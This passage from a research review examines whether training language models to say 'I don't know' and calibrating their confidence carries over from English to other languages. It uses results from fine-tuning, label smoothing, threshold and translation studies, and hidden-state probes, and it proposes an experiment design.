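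On average, Llama-3's error rate improved from 45.3% to 34.7%, and its hallucination rate worsened from 26.8% to 44.7%, so the model seems to have become somewhat more likely to say yes. The results for individual languages are very different. The table restates them as the share of questions the model declined before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives the difference between the two shares in percentage points, which would be zero for a model that declined at random.

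| Language | Training questions with an answer | Unanswerable declined (%) | Answerable declined (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93% | 80.4 → 17.0 | 53.6 → 6.0 | 26.8 → 11.0 |
| Russian | 82% | 73.2 → 14.6 | 46.4 → 8.3 | 26.8 → 6.3 |
| English | 73% | 80.8 → 56.0 | 41.6 → 31.2 | 39.2 → 24.8 |
| Telugu | 63% | 86.8 → 100.0 | 65.6 → 87.5 | 21.2 → 12.5 |
| Swahili | 49% | 96.0 → 57.8 | 80.8 → 32.5 | 15.2 → 25.3 |
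| Bengali | 45% | 80.0 → 87.5 | 56.0 → 70.8 | 24.0 → 16.7 |
| Chinese | 27% | 35.6 → 80.0 | 6.0 → 50.4 | 29.6 → 29.6 |
| Hindi | 26% | 85.6 → 38.5 | 56.8 → 14.9 | 28.8 → 23.6 |
| Korean | 12% | 68.4 → 90.3 | 35.6 → 77.2 | 32.8 → 13.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 55% | 73.2 → 55.3 | 45.3 → 34.7 | 27.9 → 20.6 |

The model shifted much further towards "Yes, answer is present" in Arabic and Russian, and it shifted towards "I don't know" in Bengali, Telugu and Korean. Thakur and colleagues write that it always answered yes in Arabic, but their own figures show that it declined 17% of the unanswerable questions.

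These shifts partly cancel out in the average. The average rate of false abstentions fell by 10.6 points, but the rate in Chinese rose from 6.0% to 50.4%. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the model now refused half of the Chinese questions it had the material to answer. The average after fine-tuning was 34.7%, but very few languages were close to it, and individual rates ranged from 4.2% in Thai to 87.5% in Telugu.

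The mix of labels in the training data might explain some of this. In Arabic, 93% of the questions available for fine-tuning had an answer, so a model could do well in training by nearly always saying that an answer was present. In Korean, 88% had no answer, and the model learned to say "I don't know". But Telugu and Hindi don't fit this explanation. Most of the Telugu questions had an answer, yet the model declined nearly all of them, and the reverse happened in Hindi. Thakur and colleagues don't examine the label mix as a cause, and testing it would require a training run with balanced labels.

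Swahili was one of only four languages in which the difference grew. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 had one of its lowest hallucination rates there, at 4.0%, but it also declined 80.8% of the Swahili questions that did have a relevant passage. It was saying "I don't know" to most Swahili questions, whether or not they were answerable. In Yoruba, it declined 98.4% of the unanswerable questions and 91.7% of the answerable ones. The low hallucination rates may also be partly because, as Thakur and colleagues suggest, low-resource languages have small Wikipedias, whose passages are easier to recognise as irrelevant.

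Some of the fall in the difference in Arabic and Telugu may come from a shifted threshold, since a model that declines nearly everything, or nearly nothing, will have a small difference even if its confidence still helps tell the questions apart. After fine-tuning, Mistral declined fewer of the unanswerable questions on average (55.7%, down from 60.0%) and more of the answerable ones (46.1%, up from 25.5%). A change of threshold alone can't explain this, because it would move both rates in the same direction.

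Thakur and colleagues also tried three prompt variations on Mistral without fine-tuning it: telling the model it was an evaluator, repeating the instructions at the end, and asking for a step-by-step explanation first. The average hallucination rate ranged from 30.3% to 55.9% depending on the prompt, and the error rate moved in the opposite direction. But the gap between the share of unanswerable questions Mistral declined and the share of answerable ones it declined stayed between 32 and 36 points with every prompt, including the original, compared with under 10 points after fine-tuning. Changing the prompt therefore made Mistral more or less cautious but barely changed its ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, which fine-tuning reduced.

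### Missing from the passage or missing from memory

All of these tests measure whether a model can detect if a passage contains an answer, which it can often do by comparing the passage with the question. A model answering from memory has no text to check, so it has to rely on some internal signal of whether the fact it is about to state is right.

The two tasks can require opposite responses. One of NoMIRACL's English examples pairs a question about who won the Abel Prize in 2022 with ten passages about the prize and some mathematicians, none of which names the winner. NoMIRACL counts "I don't know" as the correct reply, even if the model could name the winner, Dennis Sullivan, from memory. Without the passages, the same model should answer the question.

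The right response to these questions, as to other unanswerable ones, is the same in every language, so even perfect transfer on these tests would not show that a model can identify which facts it gets wrong in Swahili. Even in English, R-Tuning trained models to decline unanswerable questions but did not reliably teach them which other questions they could answer.

These tests also don't show whether a model trained to say "I don't know" would start saying "sijui" to someone who writes to it in Swahili. XLM-R only marks a question as having no answer, and NoMIRACL's instructions are in English for all 18 languages and supply the English phrase.

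### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that trains a model to abstain using only English examples and then reports, for each language, how well it abstains when answering from memory. Abstention training methods and multilingual sets of factual questions both exist, but nobody seems to have combined them and separated the questions the model can answer from those it can't in each language.

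Such an experiment would start with one multilingual model and make several versions of it:

- the original model, with an instruction that allows it to say "I don't know";
- a version fine-tuned on English questions with ordinary answers and no abstentions;
- versions trained to abstain in English by R-Tuning, by preference optimization and by reinforcement learning;
- a version trained on the R-Tuning examples with the "I don't know" labels shuffled, so that they fall on questions at random;
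- versions trained with labels made separately in each test language, to show how much better the model could do.

The second version is needed to separate the effect of the abstention labels from the effect of more English text, since ordinary English text changed how often the model abstained in Turkish in M2QA. The shuffled version would learn to decline questions but not when to decline them. If R-Tuning did no better than the shuffled version in Swahili, only the tendency to decline would have transferred.

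Tests should use languages that separate the effect of script from the effect of the amount of training text, because Aggarwal and colleagues' results suggest that both matter. French and Japanese would be a suitable pair of high-resource languages in different scripts, and Swahili and Nepali a similar low-resource pair. Chinese or Thai would be worth adding because neither normally puts spaces between words.

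Researchers would ask the model each question several times in every language to find out which ones it can answer correctly. They should do this before the abstention training, because a trained model can decline questions it could have answered. They should repeat the test after training, with an instruction to answer regardless, in case training has made the model less able to answer correctly. Speakers of each language would need to check the grading, at least on a sample.

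Each question would then fall into one of four groups, according to whether the model knows the answer in English, in Swahili, in both or in neither. The groups matter because different kinds of transfer predict different behaviour:

| The model knows the answer in | If only the habit transferred | If it follows what it knows in English | If it follows what it knows in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
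| Both languages | Declines some | Answers correctly | Answers correctly |
| English only | Declines the same share | Answers wrongly | Declines correctly |
| Swahili only | Declines the same share | Declines wrongly | Answers correctly |
| Neither | Declines the same share | Declines correctly | Declines correctly |

The two middle rows matter most. A model that applied its English knowledge boundary unchanged in Swahili would score well on questions it can answer correctly in both languages or in neither, and those might be most of the test. But it would give confident wrong answers in Swahili to questions it can answer correctly only in English.

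This would require a fairly large test. In the invented example with 100 questions, the model knew 70 answers in English and 40 in Swahili. If the 40 were all among the 70, the English-only group would contain only 30 questions, and a measured abstention rate of 50% there would have a margin of error of about 18 points. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 6 points. The Swahili-only group would probably be smaller still, so researchers should include the kind of local facts that models often know best in the local language.

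For each language, the results should include the share of unknown questions declined, the false-abstention rate, and the number of correct and wrong answers. Comparing error rates at the same coverage would show whether a version had become better at distinguishing known from unknown questions or only declined more often. AUROC would show whether the model could still distinguish them, even where its threshold for declining is badly set. Counting refusals by the language they are written in would show whether "sijui" (Swahili for "I don't know") had also become more likely.

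## What English fine-tuning does to confidence in other languages

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but other studies are relevant to one part of it, the abstention threshold. If a model learns in English to decline when its confidence is below a certain level, it will decline at the right point in Swahili only if the same confidence means the same chance of being right in both languages. Four studies from 2026 compare confidence with accuracy in many languages. None involved training a model to say "I don't know", and only one includes training runs described as English-only.

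### The same threshold in two languages

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. By the break-even formula given earlier, answering pays when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A developer tests the model in English, finds that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and allows the model to give them. In Swahili, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right only 50% of the time. The average score for each of these answers is

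English: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2

Swahili: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.0

Over 100 such answers, the model gains 20 points in English and loses 100 in Swahili. It would have done better in Swahili by declining all 100 questions, which scores 0.

A higher threshold for Swahili would help only if the answers the model was more confident in were still more likely to be right. If Swahili answers with a confidence of 0.95 were right 85% of the time, the developer could keep those and decline the rest. If they too were right only half the time, no threshold would make answering worthwhile. The developer could at least discover the problem with little data. If half of 50 graded Swahili answers at this confidence are right, the margin of error is about 14 points, which is small enough to rule out 75%.

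Confidence can also be too low. If Swahili answers with a confidence of 0.6 were right 80% of the time, a model following the same rule would withhold them and lose an average of 0.2 points per question.

### Instruction-tuning raised confidence more than accuracy

Instruction-tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and it turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on calibration in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They tuned the base versions of Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on three public datasets, Alpaca, OpenHermes and the Tulu 3 mixture.

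Huang and colleagues then tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, each with the same questions in every language. GlobalMMLU has about 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages, with four options per question. MMLU-ProX has about 12,000 in each of 29 languages, with up to ten options. They calculated the model's probability for each option, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer.

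Averaged over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, tuning Gemma on OpenHermes raised accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2% and expected calibration error from 0.051 to 0.317. Llama's accuracy barely changed (43.1% to 43.9%), but its calibration error rose from 0.023 to 0.071. The most striking case in Swahili is Mistral tuned on Alpaca, which answered 28.0% of the questions correctly both before and after tuning, while its calibration error rose from 0.056 to 0.295.

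The table shows GlobalMMLU results for OpenHermes in three languages. The last column shows the calibration error after the same tuning with label smoothing, which the next part explains.

| Model and language | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Calibration error, before → after | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 46.1 → 52.9 | 0.032 → 0.311 | 0.045 |
| Gemma, Swahili | 32.3 → 35.6 | 0.045 → 0.311 | 0.044 |
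| Gemma, Yoruba | 27.6 → 29.6 | 0.068 → 0.240 | 0.065 |
| Mistral, English | 57.6 → 59.0 | 0.022 → 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Mistral, Swahili | 28.0 → 29.5 | 0.056 → 0.078 | 0.064 |
| Mistral, Yoruba | 26.5 → 28.9 | 0.069 → 0.064 | 0.062 |
| Llama, English | 60.3 → 62.7 | 0.020 → 0.074 | 0.014 |
| Llama, Swahili | 35.6 → 35.5 | 0.039 → 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Llama, Yoruba | 30.8 → 31.0 | 0.052 → 0.054 | 0.065 |

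Huang and colleagues use Yoruba as their main example because the tuning data contained none of it. Guessing would score 25%, so the models knew very little in Yoruba before tuning and not much more afterwards. Gemma's Yoruba answers were right 30% of the time, and if it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence in them was about 54%.

But calibration error rose more in English than in Yoruba, a low-resource language, for all three models, and for Mistral and Llama it hardly changed in Yoruba. Tuning did not always make calibration worse. On MMLU-ProX, Mistral's average error fell from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes. Huang and colleagues describe their tuning data as high-resource but don't say it is English-only, so this is only an approximate test of English training.

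Whether a threshold transfers depends on whether confidence is wrong by the same amount in both languages. After tuning, Gemma's calibration error was 0.311 in both English and Swahili, so a very high threshold set to compensate for overconfidence in English might work about as well in Swahili. A model with a small error in English and a larger one in Swahili would be more dangerous, because English tests would not reveal the larger error.

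### Label smoothing

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the correct output a target probability of 1 and every other output a target of 0. The loss keeps falling as the model's probability for the correct output approaches 1, so training favours ever greater confidence. Label smoothing takes a small share of the target, β, and spreads it evenly over all K possible outputs. The loss for one example x is

L = − Σₖ [ (1 − β) · δₖ + β/K ] · log P(k | x)

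where P(k | x) is the model's probability for output k, and δₖ is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others. With β = 0 this is the ordinary loss. When a language model is being tuned, the outputs are all the words and word pieces in its vocabulary, but four outputs make the arithmetic easier to follow.

With K = 4 and β = 0.1, the target probability is 0.925 for the correct output and 0.025 for each of the others. A model that matches these targets exactly has a loss of 0.349. If it becomes more confident and raises its probability for the correct output to 0.99, its loss rises to 0.437. The same change would lower the ordinary loss from 0.078 to 0.010.

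Huang and colleagues found that smoothing with β = 0.1 reduced the average calibration error for every combination of model and tuning dataset, on both sets of questions. For Gemma with OpenHermes on GlobalMMLU, the error fell from 0.317 to 0.044, while accuracy went from 37.2% to 37.0%. They added no data in low-resource languages. A likely reason for the improvement is that the model uses the same output layer for every language. If tuning on high-resource text makes the model produce extreme probabilities, it may do so in Yoruba too, and penalizing them during tuning would then help in both. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

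Smoothing sometimes made calibration worse. When Mistral was tuned on Alpaca, its calibration error in Amharic rose from 0.144 without smoothing to 0.204 with β = 0.1 and 0.321 with β = 0.2. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 also cut that model's English accuracy from 55.1% to 46.9%.

Even where smoothing improves calibration, it may do little for abstention, because good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. Huang and colleagues do not report AUROC or any other measure of discrimination, so it is unclear whether the smoothed models assigned higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

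### Models that give a probability for each option

The other three studies are about *decision models*, language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each of a fixed set of options. For example, a company's software might use one to sort customer messages, acting on the most probable option if its probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise passing the message to a person.

A decision model always picks an option, and a separate program determines whether to use it, so tests of these models cannot show whether learning to say "I don't know" in English carries over to other languages. The task is also easier, because the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options rather than produce it from memory. A developer can change the threshold for using an answer in Swahili by changing one number in the program, whereas a model trained to abstain has its threshold built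 into its weights, and changing it for one language would take a different prompt or more training. Tests of decision models do directly show calibration and discrimination, which any abstaining model also needs.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of the top 27 open-weight decision models from a public leaderboard that ranks models by their performance in English. They compared each model's results in English with its results on the same items in 13 other languages. The tasks included knowledge questions, reading comprehension, reasoning and detecting harmful requests.

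Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Confidence fell too, but only about half as much. For each model, Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. The table gives averages over the 25 models.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers (%) | AUROC, English → this language |
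|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6 | 0.898 → 0.877 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1 | 0.878 → 0.851 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4 | 0.882 → 0.868 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6 | 0.882 → 0.856 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0 | 0.895 → 0.853 |
| All 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6 | 0.889 → 0.867 |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted fewer answers. On knowledge questions, the closest of these tasks to answering from memory, accuracy fell by 6.5 points on average and confidence by 3.3.

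The lower AUROC means that confidence also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones less reliably outside English, so changing the threshold could not fully correct the problem. Restoring 95% accuracy meant accepting only 73% of answers on average in the other languages, and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

These averages probably understate the problem because machine translation made some of the test items easier. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on items translated by people, but by only 0.6 on items that Du and colleagues translated with a language model. When they gave the models both kinds of translation of the same items, the models did better on the machine version in all 23 comparisons. In Tamil reading comprehension, they scored 92.6% on the machine version and 83.5% on the human version. A multilingual test of abstention built by machine translation could therefore make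 transfer look better than it is.

### English-only and multilingual training compared

Developers of the published models rarely disclose their training data, so Du and colleagues also did 81 training runs of their own. They started from three untuned models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen3.5 27B. In the main comparison, they trained each one on 24,000 items, either all in English or half in English and half in other languages. One multilingual mix left out Tamil and Swahili, and another included them.

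The table shows how much more overconfident each model was in the other languages than in English, in percentage points. A score of zero means that confidence fell as much as accuracy did.

| Base model | Untuned | English only | 11 languages, without Tamil and Swahili | All 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

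English-only training reduced the extra overconfidence in both Qwen models. It also did so in Gemma, but by less than 1 point, which Du and colleagues treat as noise. Adding other languages to the training did not clearly help the Qwen models. This is the best available evidence that English fine-tuning can make confidence in other languages more useful.

The results of Du and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do not necessarily conflict, because the two experiments differ in what they trained and what they measured. Du and colleagues trained and tested their models on choosing among options, while Huang and colleagues trained theirs on general instructions. Du and colleagues also measured overconfidence relative to English, so a rise that was equal in every language would not appear in their figures. Label smoothing increased this excess over English from 1.1 to 1.8 points, but by their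 own standard that difference is within the noise.

Training did much less for accuracy. Untuned Qwen3.8 scored 21.4 points lower in Tamil than in English. English-only training left the gap at 19.6 points, and the mix that included Tamil reduced it to 14.4. With 8,000 Tamil items among the 24,000, the gap was still 11.9 points. Gemma's gap stayed near 4 points in all of these mixes, so most of the difference between the models comes from what they learned before fine-tuning. This is fairly encouraging for abstention, since the model doesn't need to learn more Tamil facts to get better at identifying which ones it lacks.

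English training could also make a model worse at a task in another language with little effect in English. When Du and colleagues added English training examples of judging whether a passage was relevant to a question, Qwen3.8's accuracy on that task fell from 93.7% to 67.0% in Tamil but changed by no more than 3 points in English. The NoMIRACL tests also required models to recognise irrelevant passages. Other skills transferred well. English examples of when to call a software tool raised accuracy on that decision in Tamil from 70.7% to 91.3%, though a language model had translated those test items.

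Most runs used a single random seed, and each benchmark had at most 100 items per language. The results for individual languages are therefore less reliable than the averages.

### Correct answers withheld

A fixed threshold can also fail by rejecting too many correct answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested commercial decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models had to choose which of 59 options matched what the user wanted, and a program accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. The researchers wrote down their main analysis before sending the first request.

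For the request "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. Only the English answer passed the program's threshold. Across all requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the program accepted the English version 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average, depending on the model.

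With gpt-6-luna, the program accepted 59% of answers in English and 36% in Swahili. The accepted answers were nearly as reliable in Swahili (5.8% wrong) as in English (5.1% wrong). But the program withheld a correct answer for 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% in English. Expected calibration error did not reveal this difference, because a model can be about equally well calibrated in two languages but much less certain in one.

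Lower accuracy outside English accounts for only part of the difference. When Yao and colleagues recalculated the results as if each language had the same accuracy, the program's acceptance rate was still 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points higher for English answers.

The same model had the opposite problem on another task, where it was overconfident in Swahili. In a smaller exploratory test, Yao and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna whether one sentence followed from another. At the same threshold of 0.9, 11% of the accepted answers were wrong in English and 28% in Swahili. With an error penalty of 3, the average accepted answer would earn 0.56 points in English and lose 0.12 in Swahili, much as in the invented example above. A developer who lowered the Swahili threshold because the voice assistant was too cautious would get worse results on this second task.

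Setting a separate threshold for each language helps, but it does not remove English's advantage. When Yao and colleagues chose a threshold for each language that kept errors among accepted voice-assistant answers near 5%, the program still accepted 17 to 19 percentage points more answers in English than in other languages on average. Thresholds based on few examples are also unreliable. With 300 labelled requests per language, the researchers could show with 90% confidence that errors would stay within 5% in only 63% of cases for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's.

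### Calibration without good ranking

In Indonesia's regional languages, calibration held up better than discrimination. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model that its developer, TypeSafe AI, describes as tuned mainly on English. The researchers used one set of sentences labelled by sentiment in ten regional languages as well as Indonesian and English, and two more sets labelled by sentiment or emotion in seven regional languages. They registered their hypotheses before opening the test data.

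Calibration error was lower in the regional languages than in Indonesian by 0.036 and 0.020 on the two sentiment sets, and not significantly different on emotion. The researchers had predicted it would be higher. Jev's confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy.

However, its confidence seemed to rank answers less well. Fadli and colleagues measured this by sorting answers from most to least confident, calculating the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these rates. The average was higher, and so worse, in the regional languages on all three sets, by 0.039 to 0.090. This is weaker evidence of poor ranking than it looks, because the average also rises when a model makes more mistakes. If confidence carried no information, the average would equal the overall error rate. The fall in AUROC that Du and colleagues found is better evidence, since AUROC does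 not depend directly on how many answers are wrong.

The regional sentences were all translated from Indonesian, and judging sentiment is very different from recalling a fact, so the same pattern may not hold for factual questions.

### Translating the input into English first

A developer can also avoid relying on confidence in another language by translating each request into English before it reaches the model. Yao and colleagues used gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate all 50,000 of their non-English requests. Among requests that a decision model got right in both languages, the program had accepted the English versions 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often. After translation, the difference was 0.8 to 1.4 points.

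The table shows the effect in Swahili. Scores are points per 100 requests, calculated from the rounded figures. Each correct accepted answer earns 1 point, each withheld answer earns 0, and each error loses 3 or 9 points, depending on the penalty. A threshold of 0.9 suits a penalty of 9 if confidence is well calibrated.

| Model and input | Accepted (%) | Wrong among accepted (%) | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
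|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, English | 59 | 5.1 | 47 | 29 |
| OpenAI, Swahili | 36 | 5.8 | 28 | 15 |
| OpenAI, Swahili translated | 58 | 7.1 | 42 | 17 |
| Microsoft, English | 75 | 3.6 | 64 | 48 |
| Microsoft, Swahili | 41 | 5.2 | 32 | 20 |
| Microsoft, Swahili translated | 72 | 4.8 | 58 | 37 |
| Perplexity, English | 78 | 3.6 | 67 | 50 |
| Perplexity, Swahili | 48 | 4.0 | 40 | 29 |
| Perplexity, Swahili translated | 76 | 6.1 | 57 | 30 |

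With a penalty of 3, translation helps all three models a lot. With a penalty of 9, most of the benefit disappears for the OpenAI and Perplexity models, because too many of the extra accepted answers are wrong. Translation made these models more confident when answering Swahili requests than their accuracy justified.

The Swahili requests had been translated from English, so translating them back might have been unusually easy. Across all languages, 18.4% of the translations back into English matched the original wording apart from case, punctuation and spacing. The improvement remained when Yao and colleagues excluded those cases. They also tested requests written by native speakers of Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Among requests that a model got right both in the original language and in machine translation into English, the program accepted the translation more often, by 13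 to 32 points on average.

Translation was less successful for Indonesia's regional languages. Fadli and colleagues translated sentences from these languages into Indonesian with NLLB-200, a much smaller translation model, and Jev's accuracy fell in 6 of 13 comparisons. It rose by 11.7 points in Buginese, where Jev had been weakest. Human-written Indonesian versions of the Buginese sentences raised accuracy by 37.2 points, so the machine translation lost much of the possible gain.

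Translating factual questions into English would make the model rely on what it knows in English. That could help with facts it can recall only in English, but it would hurt where the model knows more in the local language, as many frontier models did on the exam questions in *INCLUDE-2.0*. The system would also have to translate the answer, or the "I don't know", back into the user's language.

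## Whether a model's sense of not knowing is shared between languages

English abstention training would carry over most easily if a model represented "I can't answer this" the same way in every language. Fine-tuning could then link that state to the words "I don't know", and the same state would be present when the model failed to recall a fact in Swahili. Researchers look for such a state with probes, which read a model's internal activations instead of its replies.

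### Training a probe in one language and testing it in another

For every word or word piece it processes, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers called a *hidden state*. Researchers train a linear probe in four steps:

1. Ask the model questions in one language and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position, such as the end of the question or the end of the answer.
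3. Find a list of weights v and a constant b that make p = σ(v · h + b) close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Here σ is the logistic function, as in the DPO formula.
4. Test the probe on questions left out of the training.

To test transfer, they keep v and b fixed and apply the probe to hidden states from another language.

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two numbers. In English, questions the model can answer lie around (3, 1) and questions it can't answer lie around (1, 1), so a probe can separate them by checking whether the first number is above 2. In Swahili, the two groups lie around (1.5, 4) and (−0.5, 4). The difference between the groups is the same as in English, but both have shifted. The English probe would label every Swahili question as one the model can't answer. It would still rank all the questions the model can answer above those it can't,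 giving a perfect AUROC of 1, so the signal would transfer to Swahili even though the threshold would not.

When a probe works in a language it wasn't trained on, this shows that hidden states for known and unknown questions differ in roughly the same direction in both languages. The model may not use this difference when it writes a reply, however. A probe can also learn anything else that correlates with the labels, such as how obscure the names in a question are.

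### False premises and invented names

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested transfer on three kinds of data:

- **Questions with true or false premises**, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?", in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao.
- **Questions about real or invented people, places and works**, in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.
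- **True and false statements**, in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian and Thai.

A model needs some knowledge to notice that Google didn't release ChatGPT. But each item has the same correct label in every language and for every model, so these items don't test how a model handles questions whose answers it doesn't know.

Xiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and language in several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using the hidden state at the end of the question. They then tested each probe in every language. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Across models, probes transferred best from the middle layers of Llama and the middle to upper layers of Qwen, and less well from the final layers. This fits the account in *Paths Not Taken*, in which the conversion into the question's language happens in the later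 layers.

Even at the best layer, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English but 79% accurate in Khmer. Transfer was usually better. In one comparison, probes averaged 86.8% in the language they were trained on and 84.0% in the others. Probes trained on Khmer kept most of their accuracy in other languages, but probes trained on high-resource languages did poorly on low-resource ones. Transfer from high-resource to low-resource languages was the weakest, and it matters most for English-only training.

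### Aligning languages without retraining the model

If two languages differ mainly in where their hidden states lie, as in the example with two numbers, researchers can correct for that before applying the probe. Xiao and colleagues tried two such corrections. *Mean shifting* moves every hidden state x in the new language by the same amount:

x′ = x + (μₛ − μₜ)

where μₛ is the average hidden state in the language the probe was trained on, and μₜ is the average in the new language. In the example, the averages are (2, 1) for English and (0.5, 4) for Swahili, so the shift is (1.5, −3). It puts both Swahili groups exactly where the English ones are.

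*Linear projection* can also rotate and stretch the hidden states. It uses a set of translated questions. Each row of the matrix Xₛ is the hidden state for one question in the probe's language, and the same row of Xₜ is the hidden state for its translation. The method finds the matrix W that brings the translations closest to the originals:

W = argmin ‖Xₛ − XₜW‖² = Xₜ⁺Xₛ

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and Xₜ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Xₜ. A new hidden state x, written as a row, then becomes x′ = xW. Neither correction needs labels in the new language.

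The projection also worked on questions left out of the fitting, where it nearly closed the gap between languages. This test mattered because the projection could easily have overfitted. There were only a few hundred translated pairs and thousands of dimensions, so many different matrices would fit the pairs exactly, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of them.

Mean shifting helped most in the early layers. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 75.6% at layer 4, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% at layer 18, where the languages were already close together. Averages from unrelated questions worked almost as well, so a developer could use this method without translations.

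Probes trained on other languages sometimes transferred better than those trained on English. With projection, Qwen2.5-14B's best result in Khmer (88.2%) came from a probe trained on Malay, and its best in Lao (86.6%) came from one trained on Thai.

These corrections change only the probe's input. The model's replies stay the same unless a separate program uses the probe to withhold an answer or ask the model to try again.

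### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to translate questions, for example from Khmer to English. The training data contained no answers and no labels showing which questions were answerable. After training on Khmer and English, probes on Qwen2.5-7B distinguished true from false premises with 88% accuracy on average at the best layer, a gain of 2.3 percentage points. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, training on other language pairs raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

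On questions about real and invented names, accuracy in Chinese rose from 93.6% to 95.9% after Khmer–English training, but changed by less than half a percentage point in the other four languages. Xiao and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safeguards in the model's strongest language, which they compare to a self-defence reflex. Training a second model to translate only answerable questions could test this.

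They measured the benefits of alignment and translation training only by probe accuracy, so it is unknown whether either would make a model abstain more often or more accurately. They tested models' replies only on questions with false premises, with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table gives the percentage handled correctly, without → with the hint.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | Khmer | Lao |
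|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.6 → 41.5 | 19.7 → 44.2 | 8.2 → 11.6 | 0.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 58.5 → 72.1 | 61.9 → 68.0 | 33.3 → 44.9 | 31.3 → 38.1 |

The hint raised the scores in every case, which suggests that the models could recognise more false premises than they pointed out without it. However, every question in this test had a false premise, so the scores would also have risen if the hint had just made the models more likely to challenge any question. The very low scores in Lao may partly reflect how badly the smaller model writes Lao.

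### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) came closer to testing what a model knows in each language. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, using about 5,200 factual questions from MKQA (a translated set of real search queries) and about 4,200 exam questions from Global-MMLU that made sense without their multiple-choice options. Another language model judged the answers in each language separately, so a question could count as known in English and unknown in Japanese.

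Kyriakou and colleagues' probe reads a weighted average of all the model's layers and learns the weights in training. Removing the middle layers hurt its performance most. The main experiments used probes trained on French, but they also report results for probes trained on English.

The table shows how the English probes did on MKQA when given hidden states from the end of the answer. For comparison, it gives the AUROC of a probe trained and tested in the same language.

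| Language | Llama: AUROC, English probe / same-language probe | Llama: calibration error, English probe | Qwen: AUROC, English probe / same-language probe | Qwen: calibration error, English probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.13 |
| French | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Spanish | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Polish | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.21 |
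| Russian | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.20 |

In every language, the English probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but less well than a probe trained on that language. Its calibration was sometimes very poor. Llama answered only 14% of the Japanese questions correctly, and the probe's calibration error was 0.68. If the probe was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 82%. A confidence threshold that worked in English would accept far too many of Llama's wrong Japanese answers.

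Transfer was better on Global-MMLU. The English probes had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.80 in the other languages, never more than 0.06 below the same-language probe, and their calibration error was at most 0.27.

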